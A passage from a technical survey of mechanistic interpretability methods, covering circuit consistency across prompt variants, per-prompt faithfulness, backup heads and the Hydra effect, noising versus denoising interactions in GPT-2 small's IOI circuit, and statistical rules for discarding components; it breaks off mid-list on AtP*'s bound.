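Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped little, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B. But circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped almost as little (0.385), so most of the disagreement was not due to word frequency. The gap between the two means was small in every model, from 0.013 to 0.032, though statistically distinguishable from zero.

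The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, they gave the right answer on 88% of prompts from their own condition and 86% from the others. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. When the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band, the model produced the first prompt's target almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

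Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences between circuits to redundancy. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC can remove whichever it tests first without changing the output, and it must then keep the other. When the two are nearly equal in importance, a slight change in the prompts can change which one ACDC keeps. The resulting circuits differ even though the model computes the answer the same way each time.

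A test that never finds separate mechanisms would also give this result, so the researchers built a case where they knew the mechanisms were separate. They trained small transformers on a task in which a token at the start of the prompt determines the rule. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating the later attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the later MLPs did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule. Adding the parts specific to one rule's circuit to the common core did not improve accuracy on the other rule.

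The evidence that the frequency bands use a single mechanism is strong but incomplete. The 86% average hides a large asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two lower-frequency bands got 92.1% of higher-frequency prompts right, while transfer in the other direction gave only 71.7%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the low-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. Such a pair might count as one-way transfer by the standard Rai and colleagues used, which is another reason not to treat the 86 one-way pairs as 86 cases of separate mechanisms.

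Another measurement is harder to interpret. The researchers report that adding one band's specific connections to the common core helped other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. But these gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuits, while a separate analysis found that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The added connections therefore probably included some that several bands use, which would make transfer easier.

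A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result, with one model having a slight advantage of 1.9 percentage points on the band used for the search. But in both tasks the frequency bands changed only the words in a prompt, whereas name order and the number of people change its structure. A model could therefore use one mechanism across frequency bands and still use several for IOI.

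### Consistency depends on the size of the parts

Whether examples seem to use the same mechanism also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares dividing it into heads and whole MLPs with dividing it into single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the study selects the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

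A circuit is consistent if it covers most of what each example uses. It is specific if ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Across six tasks and five models, the study found:

| Parts | Median share of an example's top parts that belong to the task circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
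| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent, but ablating an unrelated task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. High consistency at this level is therefore poor evidence that a task has one mechanism of its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLPs, which the model may need for almost anything. One of the three heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token.

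Low consistency among neuron circuits doesn't show that each example has its own mechanism. The models have at least 229,376 neurons, and adding 10 and 50 may involve different neurons from adding 20 and 40 even if the steps are the same. Learned features don't clearly solve this problem, since in Gemma-2-2B their circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

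The study also found that the scoring method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. Head-and-MLP circuits found for the same task by two gradient-based methods had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found for different tasks by one method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), had an index of 0.56. Comparing circuits from papers that used different methods is therefore little help in determining whether the tasks share a mechanism.

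### Faithfulness on single prompts

If a circuit describes only some of the prompts, its faithfulness should vary from prompt to prompt. The published figure of 87% for the IOI circuit can't show this variation, because it is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's mean. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the ratio for each prompt instead. Few ratios were near 100%, and some were above 10,000%. Prompts with the subject's name first had systematically higher ratios than those with the indirect object first.

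Two invented prompts show how such scores can arise:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% | 0.6 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% | 1.0 |

The ratio of the means is 4.5/4.1, or 110%, while the mean of the ratios is 593%. The circuit's errors on the two prompts are similar in size, but the second ratio is very large because the full model scores the two answers almost equally on that prompt.

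Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme scores come from this kind of division. When they found a separate circuit for every prompt, unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1, still varied widely. That should not happen if the cause were averaging over unlike prompts. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they allowed more.

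The worst scores occurred on prompts where the full model's output barely changed between the counterfactual and clean versions. The score divides the error by that change. The undivided error showed the opposite pattern, tending to be larger on prompts where the output changed more. This held across IOI, agreement and the year task in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They also found that a circuit of the same size reproduces less of the total on prompts with a weak response, where the denominator is small. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the most important connections contribute much more, while minor ones change little. The minor connections left out of the circuit therefore account for a larger share of the total when the response is weak.

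This is a good explanation of the extreme scores, and a ratio of 10,000% should not count as evidence of a different mechanism. But it leaves open whether the systematic difference between name orders has the same cause. A ratio can also make a large error look small. If the full model's logit difference is 10 and the circuit's is 8, the score is 80%, but the error of 2 is larger than either error in the table. Reporting both the ratio and the undivided error for each group of prompts would help separate these cases.

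### Separating mechanisms from noise

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the scoring. EAP-IG moves the input from its counterfactual to its clean version in K small steps. It records the gradient g at each step and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the connection's value a. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

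EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and CEAP gives it a score of 3. When the researchers repeated the search on new samples of the same kind of prompt, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

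Even a better method leaves some disagreement, so a researcher needs to know how much circuits vary between repeated searches on one kind of prompt before comparing different kinds. By this standard, word frequency makes very little difference to the circuits in the Pythia models. The agreement template makes a large difference in GPT-2 small, where circuits overlap substantially within each template group and almost not at all between groups. Random sampling is unlikely to produce this division, but because of redundancy, circuits from different groups could still perform equivalent computations.

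Transfer tests address that possibility, but a successful transfer is easy to misread. For example, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains enough of each separate circuit. Transfer is more informative when the circuit is as small as possible and the researcher found it using only one kind of prompt. The test also has to keep only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, as many studies do, raised the apparent accuracy of the common core by up to 85 percentage points.

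Noise is a less likely explanation when transfer fails in both directions. Rai and colleagues' threshold allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the choice of search prompts. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches within a frequency band, each circuit did almost exactly as well on the other samples' test prompts as on its own, even when the circuits shared only a minority of their connections. If EAP-IG circuits behave similarly, chance in the search probably doesn't explain the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions. A missing connection could still explain them if the model uses the same mechanism for both variants and each search happens to omit a part that only the other variant needs.

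The most direct evidence would come from ablating parts of the full model, as in the small transformers with two rules. If the model has two mechanisms, one ablation should impair performance on the first kind of prompt but not the second, and another should do the opposite. If Franco and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small is right, removing the "second item in a parallel pair" signal should impair performance far more on IOI prompts that begin with the subject's name than on those that begin with the indirect object's. This should also hold for new prompts that were not used to choose the groups.

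## Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Ablating one component measures its effect while every other component is still running. If another component can supply the same information, the measured effect may be close to zero on every prompt and become large only when the researcher removes the other component too.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small when they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" into the output and removing them should have stopped the model from completing IOI prompts correctly. With the Name Mover Heads still knocked out, the researchers repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits and called the eight strongest new ones Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like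 Name Mover Heads, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy "John".

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because it trains a model to cope with missing units. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

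They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed all later layers. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

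To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLPs also compensated. They lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is ablated.

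In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, its direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, rather than from heads taking over.

If a layer adds 1.0 to the logit and later layers make up for 0.7 of that when it is ablated, its measured total effect is 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible. But the compensation can distort a ranking, because a layer that adds only 0.4 and that later layers don't compensate for would rank higher.

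McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and factual recall, so the 70% may not apply to single heads or other tasks. They also don't know why a model would learn to compensate for ablations, which don't occur in normal use. They conjecture that training occasionally disables components, which would favor models that can work without them, but they didn't test this.

### Patching in two directions

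A researcher with a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt can patch in either direction. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts one component's output from the counterfactual prompt, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and inserts the component's clean output, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

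In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues relate the two results as follows:

NIE = m(clean run) − m(clean run with c from the counterfactual run)

PIE = m(counterfactual run with c from the clean run) − m(counterfactual run)

NIE = PIE + INT

The natural indirect effect, or NIE, is the effect Δ(x) used so far, with a counterfactual prompt supplying the replacement. The pure indirect effect, or PIE, is the same component's effect when the rest of the network is processing the counterfactual prompt. INT is the interaction between the component and everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides such a bypass. (Names vary between papers. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", defined it as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.)

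Two switches, A and B, show how the measures can differ. Both are on in the clean run and off in the counterfactual run. The output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise.

| How the switches combine | Output with both on | Output with one on | Output with both off | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
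| Each adds 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With OR, turning A off while B is on doesn't change the output, but turning A on when both are off raises it from 0 to 1. With AND, turning A off when both are on lowers the output from 1 to 0, but turning A on when both are off has no effect. Turning off both switches lowers the output by 1 in each case, but the two NIEs sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the third case.

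Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an imperfect OR gate, because the backup restores only part of the loss. A chain, in which a later head needs an earlier head's output, behaves more like an AND gate.

They illustrate a chain with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the counterfactual prompt, noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the neuron's clean output also restores the result of everything computed before it. Restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing. So denoising tends to favour components near the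 end of a circuit.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the NIE and PIE of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each counterfactual prompt used the same template as its clean prompt but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had designed such prompts to remove the information that a name occurs twice.

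The effects in the following table are mean changes in the logit difference.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
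| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into a counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any head, but replacing its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Replacing L9H6's output even improves the model's performance on average. A search based on noising would therefore count L9H6, one of the three Name Mover Heads, among the most harmful heads in the model. The four backup heads that resemble Name Mover Heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

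Ranking by PIE misses other parts of the circuit. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. Their PIEs are small because their signal is useless in the counterfactual run. Even if a researcher restores the signal that "John" has occurred before, the Name Mover Heads can't copy "Mary" from a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie. These heads' effects on the clean prompt come almost entirely from interaction.

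A search in only one direction will therefore miss one of these groups. All the figures are also averages over prompts, and the effects vary a lot around those averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the size of its mean.

### The choice of counterfactual prompt

How large the interaction is depends partly on how similar the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

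INT = δ_M · H̄ · δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the metric as a function of the residual stream. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond linearly.

Suppose the output is the product of two signals, a × b, and both are 1 on the clean prompt. If both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt, component a has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1, as with the AND switches. If the counterfactual prompt is similar enough to the clean one that both signals are 0.9, the NIE is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the PIE is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the INT is 0.01. The output is a × b in both cases, but the interaction accounts for all of the NIE in the first case and a tenth of it in the second.

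The rankings in GPT-2 small follow this pattern. For subject–verb agreement, where the counterfactual changes one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE is 0.996. For IOI, the correlation is 0.919 when the counterfactual swaps the two names and 0.509 when it uses three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names is 0.15.

Closely matched prompts thus make the two directions agree, but they can also hide part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI prompt, which apply as follows to "When Mary and John … John gave":

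| Counterfactual names | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name occurs twice | Components that track the value and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | The names, but not where the repetition occurs | Components that track the value of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice | Components that detect the repetition |
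| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names and the repetition | All the relevant components |

When the counterfactual prompt swaps the names, it still repeats a name, so an Induction Head that signals the repetition writes nearly the same vector on both prompts, and patching it has little effect. All four Induction Heads then drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second when the counterfactual uses three new names.

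A small measured interaction may mean only that the prompts were too similar to reveal a larger one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompts for working out what a component tracks, and prompts that vary everything relevant for confirming a whole circuit.

Some artificial test models have the same limitation. Researchers often evaluate circuit-discovery methods on transformers compiled from short programs with the tool Tracr, because they know the correct circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can do well on these models even if it can't handle interactions.

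### Which heads compensate for which

INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the network as a whole. To measure how two heads interact with each other, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated how much one head's NIE changes when the other is already ablated. In the switch example, this pairwise interaction has the opposite sign to INT. It is +1 for OR, because each switch matters more without the other, and −1 for AND, because neither matters once the other is off.

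Their results show that three of the heads usually described as backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, are not backups for the Name Mover Heads. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads changed these heads' NIEs by at most 0.02, so they contribute about the same amount whether or not the Name Mover Heads are present. They do behave like Name Mover Heads and have negative INT, which suggests redundancy. Wang and colleagues had selected the eight backup heads by their direct effect after the knockout, so a head could pass that test even if its effect had not grown.

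Other heads compensate when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. L10H2's NIE grew from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the ablation.

The largest reported change was in L10H7, which suppresses names that the model is about to copy. Its NIE went from −1.25 to +0.27 when the Name Mover Heads were missing, a change of 1.52. The changes in all eight supposed backup heads add up to 1.06. This comparison suggests that the model compensates for the missing Name Mover Heads largely because L10H7 stops suppressing "Mary", although pairwise interactions needn't sum to the total compensation. The late MLPs in Chinchilla behaved similarly.

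L10H7's harm also depends on the S-Inhibition Heads. Ablating one of them, L8H6, halved that harm from −1.25 to −0.62. Without L8H6, the Name Mover Heads attend less to "Mary", so L10H7 probably has less to suppress. The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend on the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. All 36 pairwise interactions between the S-Inhibition Heads and these earlier heads are negative, as one would expect in a chain.

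Interactions between groups of heads can be larger still. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result wasn't an artefact of averaging.

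MLPs can also compensate for one another. In the task where GPT-2 small must predict a year later than the one given, ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Scoring the MLPs one at a time would understate how much the model depends on the pair.

### Redundant causes

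*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces these problems to the counterfactual definition of causation, by which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by this definition neither is a cause. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown hers. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

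Overdetermination can arise when a later neuron is near its maximum activation. Suppose either of two earlier neurons alone can raise its activation from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1.0. Ablating either one lowers the activation by only 0.1, while ablating both lowers it by 1.0. A search that tests neurons one at a time could therefore discard both.

Mueller thinks preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can ablate a known component and look for others that start to matter. He expects an ordinary search to find the primary component and miss only its backup. This assumes that the backup only partly compensates for the loss of the primary component. L9H6 has a negative NIE, so a search for components that help on IOI would miss this primary head too.

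Mueller argues that even a few omissions from a fast search could bias the results against some kinds of information, because networks may represent those kinds more redundantly than others. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push an output the same way, their contributions usually add up, so each still has a visible effect.

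Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice, so Mueller suggests using more varied prompts and patching in both directions. A researcher would keep a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or if inserting it produces the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, this rule would keep both L9H9 (for its PIE) and L5H5 (for its NIE).

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a test for circuits that leave out redundant parts. Suppose a model runs two identical chains in parallel and needs only one. A circuit containing one chain is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher removes that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete only if it and the full model perform similarly after researchers remove any subset of the circuit's components from both. The IOI circuit did well when they removed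 random subsets or whole groups of heads. But an optimised search found a subset whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Holding other components fixed

Another approach is to stop the backups from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this by patching a component while holding some later components at their values from the starting run. It calls the fixed components witnesses, a term from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation.

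If a primary head is on in the clean run and a backup turns on only when the primary is off, ablating the primary turns on the backup. The output stays at 1, so the primary's NIE is 0. Holding the backup at its clean value (off) as a witness makes the output fall to 0 when the primary is ablated, so the primary's effect becomes 1. In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads had an NIE of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the Name Mover Heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

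Witnesses don't help with simultaneous overdetermination. If two heads are both on in the clean run and either is enough to produce the output, holding one at its clean value as a witness keeps it on, so ablating the other still changes nothing. To reveal this redundancy, a researcher must patch both heads together. The witness-integrated set effect (WISE) averages over many sets of patched components and many choices of witnesses, so it covers both this case and the one where witnesses help.

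There are far too many sets to test them all in a large model. JuntaLearner, the search method that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues built on this idea, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. It gives every attention head an adjustable weight, equal at the start.
2. It draws sets of k heads at random, favouring those with higher weights, and can also draw later heads to serve as witnesses.
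3. It patches each set, measures how far the logit difference falls, and uses gradients to raise the weights of heads that make the fall larger.
4. It reduces k as training proceeds. In GPT-2 small, the standard sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can reveal effects that require several missing heads, and smaller sets help to separate the heads within them.
5. It ranks the heads by the gradients recorded during training, scaled and capped so that no single step dominates.

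The researchers compared the resulting rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill" and "net". Kill is the damage from patching the circuit as a share of the damage from patching every head, and net subtracts the average damage to other tasks. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes, giving small circuits extra weight.

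| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| NIE of each head, measured exactly | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is only about 0.01 better than patching each head separately. The tuned results are stronger but probably overstate its performance, because the researchers tried 24 to 76 configurations for each combination of model and task and reported the best one for each measure.

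These scores also provide little evidence in favour of witnesses, since none of the three standard settings uses any. According to a statistical model fitted to the training runs, starting with large sets improved all three measures in every language model compared with training on single heads. Holding every eligible later head fixed lowered all three in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the tests let all the remaining heads respond normally. Witnesses raise the scores of primary heads, but patching a small circuit of primary heads does little damage if the backups can take over.

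JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14–16 minutes on its slowest task, while measuring every head's NIE took 97 minutes. Exact measurement takes longer as the number of heads grows, whereas JuntaLearner runs for a fixed number of steps. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact measurement.

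### Reporting interaction instead of removing it

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT rather than try to eliminate it, because each way of eliminating it has a drawback. Ranking by PIE removes INT but misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Using closely matched prompts shrinks INT but misses the Induction Heads. Searching all combinations of components would account for every interaction, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

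Reporting INT takes much less computation. A researcher who has measured the NIE of every head on a pair of prompts needs only one more unpatched run and one more patched run per head to get the PIEs, and INT is the difference between the two effects. A large INT of either sign indicates that the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the IOI circuit, the signs of INT and PIE also separate heads with different functions fairly well. The Name Mover Heads have positive PIE and negative INT, the heads that detect the repetition have PIE near zero and positive INT, and the Negative Name Mover Heads have negative PIE and positive INT.

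Those interpretations relied on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which had established what the groups do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that few circuits have been analyzed by hand so thoroughly, and that INT would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many components.

INT is also a poor guide to which heads act as backups. L10H10 has an INT of −0.368 but does not respond to the loss of the Name Mover Heads, while L11H2 has an INT of 0.002 and responds more than any of the other seven supposed backups. To find heads like L11H2, a researcher has to ablate the Name Mover Heads and measure the other heads again. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 patched runs for each pair of prompts, which is feasible in GPT-2 small but would take a lot of compute in a model with thousands of heads.

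## Deciding that a component is unimportant

A circuit leaves out most of the network, so a researcher who proposes one also claims that the parts left out don't matter for the behaviour. Researchers use several rules to decide what to leave out. Some show only that other components scored higher, while others put an upper limit on a discarded component's effect.

### Cut-offs on scores and ranks

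The simplest rule is to discard every component whose average effect falls below a threshold. If the measurements are accurate, replacing any one of the discarded components alone changes the mean metric on this dataset by less than the threshold. This does not limit the effect of replacing them all together. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, so a threshold of 1% would be about 0.036. Suppose that each of the 118 heads outside the circuit had an effect just below this threshold. If the effects added up, removing all 118 heads would reduce the logit difference by about 4.2, which is more than its original value.

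A rank cut-off keeps a fixed number or share of components, so it can show only how components compare, not whether the discarded ones are unimportant. If 100 components each lower the loss by 0.05 nats and a researcher keeps ten, the 90 discarded components are just as important as the ten kept. The same rule would keep seven components that do nothing if only three of the 100 had any effect.

A rank cut-off is still useful for choosing which components to measure more carefully. Kramár and colleagues rank components by gradient estimates, then patch the top-ranked ones one at a time. This reveals which components ranked too high, but it misses important components that ranked too low to be patched.

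### Tests for a difference

A significance test asks whether an effect is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the damage from ablating a chosen direction in a layer with the damage from ablating 500 random directions in the same layer:

p = (number of random ablations that do at least as much damage + 1) / (500 + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. In the study's eight main tests, all p-values were at most 0.02 after correction for multiple testing, which is good evidence that the tested ablations did more damage than random ones.

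A high p-value is not good evidence that a component is unimportant. Suppose a researcher uses 500 random ablations to test each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The Bonferroni correction for multiple testing divides the significance level of 0.05 by 144, so a head needs a p-value below about 0.00035. With 500 ablations, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.002, so no head can pass, however large its effect. The researcher would need at least 2,879 random ablations before any head could pass.

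Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, an effect too small to matter can still be statistically distinguishable from chance.

Researchers can check how often a test misses real effects by running it on something that should have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this for an ablation test of features in the Pythia models. A feature passes if ablating it harms the prediction of a related word more than it harms other predictions. As a control, the study ablates the direction that, according to the gradient, most strongly affects that word's logit. The test detected this control in 79% of cases in layer 4 of Pythia-160M and in all cases in layer 8. A negative result is therefore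 more informative in layer 8, although the test might still miss effects weaker than the control's.

In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the detection rate was 7%, but in 93% of cases, ablating the control direction harmed the related word less than it harmed other predictions. The control did not work as intended, so the study does not use it for that model.

The study also included an activation test, in which features were activated instead of ablated. Of 405 features, 222 had failed the ablation test, and 100 of those 222 passed the activation test. Discarding all 222 after the ablation test would have eliminated many features that have an effect when activated. Similarly, inserting the output of GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads into a counterfactual run has a much larger effect than replacing it in a clean run.

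### Showing that an effect is small

Failing to detect an effect can mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too imprecise to find it. An equivalence test separates these cases by reversing the starting assumption. The researcher chooses a margin ε, below which an effect would be too small to matter, and tests

- null hypothesis: the mean effect is at least ε in size, in either direction;
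- alternative: the mean effect lies between −ε and +ε.

The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of +ε or more and the other to rule out effects of −ε or less. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within ±ε. The following invented results use ε = 0.05:

| Estimated mean effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within ±0.05? | Conclusion |
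|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.17 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | No | Yes | Small, possibly zero |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Yes | Yes | Real but small |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 to 0.23 | Yes | No | Larger than the margin |

The evidence supports keeping the first component, whose average effect could be as large as 0.17, and discarding the third, whose average effect is certainly small. A researcher who discards every component without a significant effect would do the opposite.

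Researchers should choose ε before they see the results. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, two conditions count as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference in success rates lies within ±5 percentage points. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond that range, the study reports "no difference detected". A margin fixed in advance can still be wide. Five points is 37% of the only effect the study detected, so "equivalent" there means too close for this benchmark to distinguish.

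Without a natural margin, a researcher can report the smallest ε that the data would support:

smallest ε = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

This gives 0.026 for the second row of the table. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports its results this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that such a bound rules out larger effects but doesn't show that the effects within it are negligible. That study treats one of its own bounds, ±0.427, as inconclusive.

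The standard error also has to reflect the number of independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance and finds an interval from −0.334 to 0.139, which is within the margin. But its 195 measurements come from only 75 prompts, and the paper acknowledges that the result no longer fits comfortably within the margin when each prompt is treated as one observation. Ablation studies have the same problem when they measure loss at thousands of token positions in a few documents.

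### AtP*'s bound on missed effects

Patching every component can be impossible in a large model. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons, counting each one separately at each position. Kramár and colleagues therefore start with AtP*, a version of attribution patching that adds GradDrop and a correction for attention. Attribution patching needs the correction because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token has a gradient close to zero, even if patching would move its attention elsewhere. AtP* recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for later steps.

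AtP* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to bound the effects of those it misses:

1. Rank the components with AtP* and set aside the highest scorers, for example the top 1,024.
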